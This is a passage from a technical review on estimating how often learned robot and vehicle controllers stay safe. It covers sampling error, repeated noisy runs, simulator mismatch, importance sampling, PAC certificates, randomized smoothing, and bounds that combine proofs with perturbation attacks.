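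Clement and colleagues avoid this by drawing their test starts independently of both training and model selection. *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) uses one set of scenarios to pick candidates and a fresh set to confirm them. *Cocktail* doesn't mention whether its 500 starts influenced the choice of training settings.

In *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested a program that takes over briefly when a robot seems stuck. It raised the success rate by 6.9 points in the first round, but by 3.9 points when they tested the same program again with new starting conditions and five times as many runs.

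An interval also applies only to the network that was tested, and training the same design again can produce a network with a very different success rate. Clement and colleagues trained several networks of one type to move a robot arm and tested each from 300 starts. The average success rate was 76%, with a standard deviation between networks of 22.5 points. Sampling error from 300 starts would account for only about 2.5 points. *Cocktail* reports one student of each kind per system, so its significant differences show that one network was better than another, but are weaker evidence that robust distillation usually produces a better network.

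The starts also have to resemble those in real use. Loureiro and Cunis (2026), in *Worst-Case Probability Bounds for Finite-Horizon Safety under Moment Uncertainty*, warn that the results of random sampling depend heavily on the assumed distribution of starts. They instead assume that only a few averages are known, such as the mean and spread, and compute an upper limit on the failure probability that holds for every distribution with those averages.

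### Runs that stop too early

Nitzbon and colleagues distinguish the starts that survive until time t from the smaller set that survives forever, and simulations sample only the first.

Suppose noise gives a system the same small chance of failure at every step. If 500 runs of 100 steps each, or 50,000 steps in total, finish without a failure, the chance per step could still be as high as 0.006%. At that rate, the chance of a failure within 10,000 steps, or about eight minutes of simulated time for the oscillator, would be 45%.

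Recording when each failure occurs helps show whether the runs are too short to catch every failure. The oscillator's impossible starts all fail within two steps, so a longer run would add no more of them. If failures keep occurring at a steady rate until the end of the run, a longer run will have more. *Cocktail* doesn't report when failures occur.

A run can sometimes stop early without losing accuracy. Wright and colleagues studied a pendulum whose friction changes for a while and then stays constant. They first mapped where the pendulum ends up from each state under constant friction. They then simulated each new start only until shortly after the friction had settled, and looked up the final outcome on the map. This cut one set of simulations from nearly ten days to under 12 hours. Similarly, when estimating the safe control rate, a run can stop as soon as it enters an invariant set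 inside the safe region, provided the set allows for the same errors as the test.

### Numerical error near complicated boundaries

Simulations introduce small errors because computers round numbers and usually replace continuous motion with small steps. Either kind of error can push a simulated trajectory across the boundary between safe and unsafe starts. If the boundary is smooth, the share of starts close enough to be affected is proportional to the error size ε. If it is fractal, with detail at every scale, the share is proportional to εᵅ for some α below 1. With α = 0.1, halving the share requires an error about 1,000 times smaller.

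Schultz and colleagues tested whether this makes estimates of basin stability unreliable. Their first system was a driven pendulum with four main long-term motions and fractal boundaries between their basins. They repeated the simulations with different numbers of digits, up to 16. Some starts ended in different motions depending on the number of digits. But the estimated share of each basin, based on 1,000 starts, mostly stayed within one standard error of the 16-digit result, because about as many starts switched into each basin as switched out of it.

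The second system was a mathematical map with *intermingled* basins, where every small disc that contains a sizable part of one basin also contains parts of the others. The estimates differed from the most precise one by up to 50%, with no clear trend as precision rose.

Such extreme mixing is unlikely in a test of the safe control rate. If the controller and the dynamics are continuous, a small enough change in the start changes the whole trajectory only slightly over a fixed horizon, so every unsafe start is surrounded by nearby unsafe starts. However, the surrounding unsafe region can be tiny in a chaotic system, and the argument does not hold for a controller that switches abruptly between commands.

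Schultz and colleagues suggest checking for rounding error by repeating the estimate at lower precision and comparing the change with the standard error. The same check works for the time step, which can matter more than rounding. In the oscillator's equations, a step of 0.05 moves a system with velocity 2 by 0.1 before braking affects its position. In continuous motion, full braking near the edge of the square would stop it within about 0.08. The area of impossible starts would fall from 0.22 to about 0.11, and the highest achievable rate would rise from 98.6% to about 99.3%. *Cocktail* defines the oscillator by its steps, so its rates contain no error from the time step, but a physical oscillator with the same forces would have a different highest achievable rate.

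### One noise draw per start, or many

With random noise, the same start can be safe in one run and unsafe in the next. Sheng and colleagues ran the same robot policy three times from each start in four tasks, and the outcomes differed for 39% to 60% of the starts. When they also fixed the policy's random choices in one task, all three runs had the same outcome for each of 100 starts.

For estimating the noisy rate, new starts are worth more than repeats. Let p(s₀) again be the probability of staying safe from start s₀. With n starts and m runs from each, the variance of the estimate is

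(variance of p(s₀)) / n + (average of p(s₀)(1 − p(s₀))) / (nm).

Repeating runs from the same starting state reduces only the error due to random noise within runs, so the error from sampling too few starting states remains. Suppose 90% of starting states are always safe and the other 10% fail half the time, so the safe control rate under noise is 95%. One run from each of 500 starting states gives a standard error of about 1 point. Ten runs from each of 50 starting states give a standard error of 2.2 points, although the total is still 500 runs. A tester who treated those 500 runs as independent would report an interval less than half as wide as it should be.

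In this example, repeating runs from each start can distinguish 10% of starts that fail half the time from 5% that always fail, which single runs can't do. But repeats complicate paired tests, because runs from the same start are not independent pairs. Sheng and colleagues therefore calculate their intervals by resampling whole starts, keeping each start's three repeats together.

Noise also makes comparisons between paired runs less informative. In the one task where the takeover program clearly helped, 63.5% of failed runs succeeded when the program stepped in. But 43.2% of them also succeeded when Sheng and colleagues reran the policy without it, so much of the apparent benefit was due to chance.

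Even allowing for repeated runs from the same starts may not account for all the variation. In eleven rounds with identical code and starts, the success rate of the policy on its own spanned 14.5 percentage points. Independent sampling would explain a range of about 9 points, and repeated runs from the same starts would explain only somewhat more. Sheng and colleagues did not find the cause.

### When the simulator is wrong

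More simulations bring the estimate closer to the safe control rate in the simulator, which may differ from the rate on the real system. If the simulator overstates the rate by 3 percentage points, half a million runs will give a very narrow confidence interval around a value that is about 3 points too high.

Deliberately changing the simulator can reveal problems. GS and colleagues varied the mass and friction of their simulated car by up to 25% either way in one set of tests and delayed its commands by up to five time steps in another. Their safest controller tolerated some random variation in the physics but was unreliable with delays. Sensor noise did far more harm than command noise. One car controller failed in 19.5% of runs without noise and 20.4% with the larger level of command noise, but in 74.5% with the smaller level of sensor noise.

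A ranking of controllers from clean simulations can also be wrong for a robot with slightly inaccurate sensors. In Clement and colleagues' main tests, the simulated system follows exactly the model that the controllers use for planning, and a conventional planning controller moved the robot arm to its target in every run. With errors of up to 0.001 radians in the joint angles and 0.001 radians per second in the joint speeds, its success rate fell by 49 percentage points. A neural network kept its success rate of 91.3% with errors ten times as large.

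Varying the simulator can reveal that a controller is fragile, but an interval for the real rate requires real trials, because nobody knows how the real system differs from the simulator. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) aims for an interval that contains the average performance in real environments, for any finite number of real tests. Real tests alone give a wide interval. For example, if 98 of 100 runs are safe, the Clopper-Pearson interval runs from 93.0% to 99.8%.

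## Can sampling be made to prove more?

Testers can't distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from zero with five hundred plain runs, and no number of runs can rule out an attack that nobody has tried. They can learn more from the same number of runs by choosing better starting states, and some theorems turn random samples into guarantees about runs that nobody has simulated. Most of these guarantees assume random errors, so bounding the worst-case rate usually also requires some proof.

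### Choosing starts where failures are likely

*Stratified sampling* divides the initial set into parts of known size, tests each part separately and weights the results by size. Suppose a strip along the border makes up 10% of the initial set and 10% of its starts fail, compared with 0.1% in the interior. The overall failure rate is 0.1 × 10% + 0.9 × 0.1% = 1.09%. With 500 starts drawn from the whole set, the standard error is 0.46 percentage points. With 250 drawn from the strip and 250 from the interior, it is 0.26 points. Plain sampling would need nearly 1,600 starts to match that standard error.

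*Importance sampling* does the same without fixed parts. The tester draws starts from a density q that favors dangerous starts, instead of the usual density p, and estimates the failure rate as

(1/N) Σ cᵢ p(sᵢ)/q(sᵢ),

where cᵢ is 1 if the run from start sᵢ fails and 0 otherwise. If q makes a start three times as likely as usual, a failure there counts a third as much. The estimate is therefore right on average for any q that gives every possible failure some chance of appearing.

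A badly chosen q can make the estimate unreliable even though it is right on average. Suppose 99% of the draws come from the border strip. A failure in the interior then has a weight of 0.9/0.01 = 90. About 99.5% of tests with 500 runs would find no interior failures, so their estimates would leave those failures out. In the rest, a single interior failure would add 18 percentage points to the estimated failure rate.

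The tester also has to know where failures are likely. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from each start. The finished controller failed too rarely to supply enough examples, so they used failures that earlier versions had made during training. They show that the best q is proportional to p times the square root of the failure probability. Relative to its usual frequency, a start that leads to failure once in a hundred runs should therefore be sampled a tenth as often as one that always does.

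They tested the method on a simulated car that must not hit a wall and a simulated humanoid that must not fall over.

| Task | Plain sampling | Guided sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Find one failure, car | 1,000 runs | 5 runs |
| Find one failure, humanoid | 110,000 runs | 33 runs |
| Estimate the failure rate, car | 11,000 runs | 750 runs |
| Estimate the failure rate, humanoid | 510,000 runs | 15,000 runs |

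The first two rows are medians over five controllers. In the last two rows, the estimate had to be within a factor of three of the true rate 95% of the time. Guided sampling saves much less there because an estimate has to represent every kind of failure, while a search can stop at the first one.

The method assumes that the finished controller fails in much the same situations as its earlier versions. If it fails in a new way, the prediction may label the starts that lead to those failures as safe, and the estimated failure rate will usually be too low. Uesato and colleagues could check their estimates against 5 million plain runs for the car and 20 million for the humanoid, which is practical only in a simulator that needs little computation. They suggest running plain sampling in parallel and using its result if it finds several failures, which at most doubles the computation.

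Guided sampling can estimate the rate under noise or under one particular attack, but it doesn't make a weak attack stronger. It would have helped little in *Cocktail*, where 500 plain runs found at least five failures in every test. Guided sampling is more useful for controllers that fail from fewer than one start in a thousand.

### Guarantees that hold with high probability

Counting safe rollouts gives an average over the initial set but no guarantee for any particular start. The *scenario approach* can give a guarantee for every start in a region. It checks a condition that should hold for every possible disturbance, using only a finite number of random ones.

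Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions*, apply this to systems with known dynamics f. The disturbances are independent draws from one unknown distribution. From M sampled disturbances d₁, …, d_M, a program looks for a polynomial h with

h(s) ≤ 0 outside the safe region, and

h(f(s, dⱼ)) ≥ γh(s) for every s in the safe region and every j,

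where γ is a constant between 0 and 1. If the second condition held for all possible disturbances, the states in the safe region with h(s) > 0 would form an invariant set. The program has checked it for only M of them. But if h has m adjustable coefficients and

M ≥ (2/ε)(ln(1/δ) + m),

then with confidence 1 − δ, a new disturbance keeps the system in the set with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whichever state in the set it starts from. Over k steps, the probability is at least (1 − ε)ᵏ. Guarantees of this form are called *probably approximately correct*, or PAC.

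The sample used to find h is random, so it could be unrepresentative, and δ limits the chance of that. Future disturbances are also random, and ε limits how often one of them breaks the condition. The states are not sampled, because the program uses sums of squares to check the condition for all of them at once.

In a test with two state variables, Wu and colleagues set ε to 0.01 and δ to 0.001. A polynomial of degree 4 in two variables has 15 coefficients, so the formula gives a sample of 4,382 disturbances. The program took about eight minutes and found a set that covers 65% of the safe region. From any starting state in that set, the probability of five safe steps is at least 0.99⁵, or 95%. Over 100 steps, the bound falls to 37%. Keeping the bound at 95% over 100 steps would require about 85,000 samples, each of which adds a constraint to the optimization. For a model of a jet engine,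 the method found no set at all, even with ε at 0.99.

Wu, Ong and Xue (2026), in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions*, remove the time limit for some systems. They first compute a safe set that stays invariant under every possible disturbance. They then use samples to certify a larger region from which the system is likely to reach that set within K steps without leaving the safe region. Once the system reaches the set, it stays safe forever, so the bound (1 − ε)ᴷ holds for all time.

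One of their examples shows how far such a guarantee can be from the worst case. The safe region is a disc of radius 1. A system at distance r from the center moves to a distance of

r × |0.5 + (0.4 + r²)d|,

where the disturbance d lies between −1 and 1. An attacker who always chooses d = 1 multiplies the distance by 0.9 + r², which is more than 1 whenever r² is above 0.1. The attacker can therefore drive the system out from every start beyond that radius, which means from 90% of the disc. With no time limit, the worst-case rate is exactly 10%.

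The random disturbances in this example cluster around zero, with a standard deviation of 0.07. With ε at 0.03, Wu and colleagues certified a region that covers 87% of the disc. The bound is 97% for starts that need one step to reach the invariant set and 63% for those that may need 15. On average over three repetitions, 43% of the disc had a bound of at least 80%, and 74% had one of at least 50%. These figures imply a noisy rate of about 50% or more. The true noisy rate is almost 100%, because even at the edge of the disc, only a disturbance above 0.357, about five standard deviations from zero, pushes the system out.

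A PAC guarantee allows a small share of disturbances to break the condition, so it doesn't cover an attacker. Random disturbances rarely fall in that share, but an attacker can choose one from it at every step. An attacker can also arrange individually harmless values in a harmful order that independent draws seldom produce.

The guarantee may not cover ordinary sensor errors either. Sun and colleagues note that a vision system's errors can be strongly biased and depend on the state. A camera system that misjudges a certain bend will probably misjudge it each time, so its errors are not independent draws. The examples in both PAC papers are polynomial systems, so applying the same programs to a neural network controller would first require approximating it with polynomials, as Wang and colleagues did in *Cocktail*.

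Plain simulation works better than the certificate if the aim is only to estimate the noisy rate over a fixed horizon. In the disc example, 500 safe runs out of 500 would put that rate above 99%. But the certificate covers every starting point in a region and, in the later paper, has no time limit.

### Adding noise on purpose

*Randomized smoothing* uses random runs to obtain a guarantee that does cover an attacker. The idea comes from image classification. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, extended it to controllers. At each step, the system adds fresh random noise to the sensor reading before the controller uses it. The noise has a normal distribution with standard deviation σ in each coordinate. Let p be the probability that a run with this noise and no attacker is safe. Under any attack with a total budget of B, the probability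 is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The budget B limits the square root of the sum of the squares of all the attacker's errors in the run.

When there is only one reading, the noise spreads it over a bell curve centered on the true value, and the attacker can only move the center. If the move is small compared with σ, the old and new curves largely overlap, so an outcome that was likely before the attack is still likely. The probability of a safe outcome drops most when safety depends only on which side of a threshold the reading falls, and this case gives the formula.

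Over a whole run, the attacker can see the earlier noise and adapt to it, but Kumar and colleagues proved that the formula still holds. In the worst possible system, an adaptive attacker can do no more harm than one who uses the whole budget on one coordinate of the first reading.

If p is 98.8%, the guaranteed probability is about 96% for B = σ/2, 90% for B = σ and 60% for B = 2σ. The tester only needs to do ordinary runs of the noisy controller and use a lower confidence limit in place of p, without simulating an attack or analyzing the network.

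The drawback is that the budget covers the whole run. An attacker who adds an error of Δ to each of n coordinates at each of T steps uses up

B = Δ√(nT).

For the oscillator's two coordinates and 100 steps, this is about 14Δ. With σ = 0.2, a budget of B = σ covers steady errors of only 0.014. To cover errors of 0.2 at every step with the same guarantee, σ would have to be 2.8, which is more than the distance from the center of the square to its edge, so the controller's noisy inputs would contain little information about where the oscillator was. Kumar and colleagues found the same limitation in the video game Pong, where they obtained useful guarantees for single rounds of about 100 steps but not for full games.

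The result also averages the probability of a safe run over random starts and random noise, so it is not a worst-case rate. It applies to the controller with the added noise, which may perform worse than the original.

The smoothed controllers were tested on a cartpole and on single rounds of Pong, with 10,000 runs for each estimate. Their guaranteed average reward was higher than the reward undefended controllers earned under a real attack. An attack on the smoothed controllers did much less harm than the guarantee allowed for, but Kumar and colleagues could not tell whether the bound was loose or the attack was weak. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also certifies the average total reward, treating the attack as a change in the probability distribution of the observations.

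Smoothing only the vision system removes the need for an attack budget covering the whole run. *Certified Robust Control under Adversarial Perturbations* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studies a car that estimates the road's grip from camera images. A neural network predicts the grip from many noisy copies of each image, and the car uses the median prediction. If an attack on the image is at most half as large as σ, the median stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original predictions. A controller designed for any grip within a given range then steers the car. The guarantee holds for each image separately, but it requires a limit on the network's ordinary errors. It also concerns the stability of the steering rather than a share of starting states.

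### The 2026 test on three learned controllers

*The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) applies smoothing to three neural network controllers for a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without incurring a safety penalty. It adds the noise to the controllers' commands instead of their sensor readings, with a standard deviation of about 0.2. At each step, a program checks either one noisy command or four related ones and uses the first that passes, or a fallback command if none do.

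Khilji and colleagues made one run from each of 256 fixed starts in each setting. A run counted as safe if the robot received no penalty before it reached the goal or completed 500 steps. The table shows the guaranteed share of safe runs with no attack and under any attack that shifts the commands by up to B = 0.02 in total. The last column gives the result of one simulated attack.

| Controller | Noisy commands per step | Safe runs of 256 | Guaranteed share, no attack | Guaranteed share, B = 0.02 | Safe runs of 256 under one attack |
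|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 211 | 69.4% | 65.7% | 213 |
| 1 | 4 | 210 | 69.0% | 65.3% | 214 |
| 2 | 1 | 187 | 60.0% | 56.0% | 180 |
| 2 | 4 | 189 | 60.8% | 56.8% | 187 |
| 3 | 1 | 205 | 67.0% | 63.3% | 204 |
| 3 | 4 | 207 | 67.8% | 64.1% | 202 |

Most of the difference between the observed and guaranteed shares comes from allowing for sampling error. In the first row, the observed share is 211 of 256, or 82.4%. Allowing for sampling error lowers this by 13 percentage points, and allowing for the attack lowers it by less than 4 more. The sampling allowance is large because all six guarantees have to hold together with 99.9% confidence. With 10,000 independent runs per setting, the allowance would be about 2 points.

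Spread evenly over 500 steps, the attack budget allows a shift of only 0.0009 per step, less than a two-hundredth of the noise. The guarantee also applies only to the average over these 256 starts. Most of the safe runs ended because time ran out, and the robot reached its goal in only 59 to 107 runs per setting.

The test's main limitation for sensor attacks is that it covers only shifts in the controller's commands. Khilji and colleagues state that their result does not certify robustness to altered observations. With a bound on how strongly the controller reacts to its readings, one could calculate the largest command shift that a given sensor error could cause. But the checking program also uses the readings, and the theorem assumes that an attack leaves this program unchanged.

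### Certifying some starts and attacking the rest

To bound the worst-case rate from both sides, a tester can combine proofs with attacks. Suppose a proof certifies a fraction v of the initial set, and attacks cause a failure from a fraction f of the rest. The certified starts are safe and the broken ones are not, so

v ≤ worst-case rate ≤ v + (1 − v)(1 − f).

If v = 0.8 and f = 0.2, the upper end is 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so the worst-case rate is between 80% and 96%, before sampling error. The 16% of starts that make up the gap are undecided.

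The proof and the attacks must use the same horizon and perturbation bound. The certificate must also cover every allowed attack, so v can't come from a PAC region. In the disc example, a PAC region would have put the lower end at 87% when the true worst-case rate was 10%.

If the tester calculates v exactly as a volume, only f has sampling error. Suppose attacks break 100 of 500 random starts from the uncertified part. The one-sided 95% Clopper-Pearson limit for f is then 17.1%. Using this in place of f raises the upper end to

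0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.171) = 0.966.

With 95% confidence, the worst-case rate is between 80% and 96.6%. Attacking 500 starts from the whole initial set would break about 20 of them and give an upper bound of 97.3%. This bound is slightly looser because four-fifths of the attacks would be on starts already proved safe. A few attacks on certified starts are still worthwhile because any success would reveal a mistake in the proof or the simulation.

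Some verification tools check one start at a time, so with them v is also an estimate. The tester can then draw one random sample from the whole initial set and sort the starts into certified, broken and undecided. If 400 of 500 starts are certified, 20 are broken and 80 are undecided, a 97.5% confidence limit for each end gives a range from 76.2% to 97.5%. The chance that the range misses the true rate is at most 5%.

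Testers can try as many attacks as they like on the same random sample without invalidating the upper limit. A broken start is unsafe however the tester found the attack, so broken starts can't outnumber unsafe ones. A confidence limit based on the number of broken starts is therefore cautious but valid. Choosing extra starts because they look vulnerable would bias f, unless the tester reweights them as in importance sampling.

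Counting the starts that are certain to fail can sometimes lower the upper end without any attack. RoVer-CoRe, the grid-based tool described earlier, certified 90.8% of starts for the rover with one obstacle over 2.5 seconds. But 1.6% of the initial set lay inside the obstacle and was therefore already unsafe, so the worst-case rate for that set is between 90.8% and 98.4%, up to grid error. For the oscillator, excluding the starts that no controller can save puts the upper end at 98.6%.

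More random starts reduce the sampling error but not the undecided share. In the example with v = 0.8 and f = 0.2, a better proof that certified another 10% of the initial set would narrow the range to 90–96%. Attacks that broke 10% of the initial set instead of 4% would narrow it to 80–90%. Training a controller to react less strongly to its readings can make proofs easier, but it also changes the controller under test. A tool like RoVer-CoRe can help narrow the range from both ends, because it certifies some starts and produces candidate attacks to try from the others.
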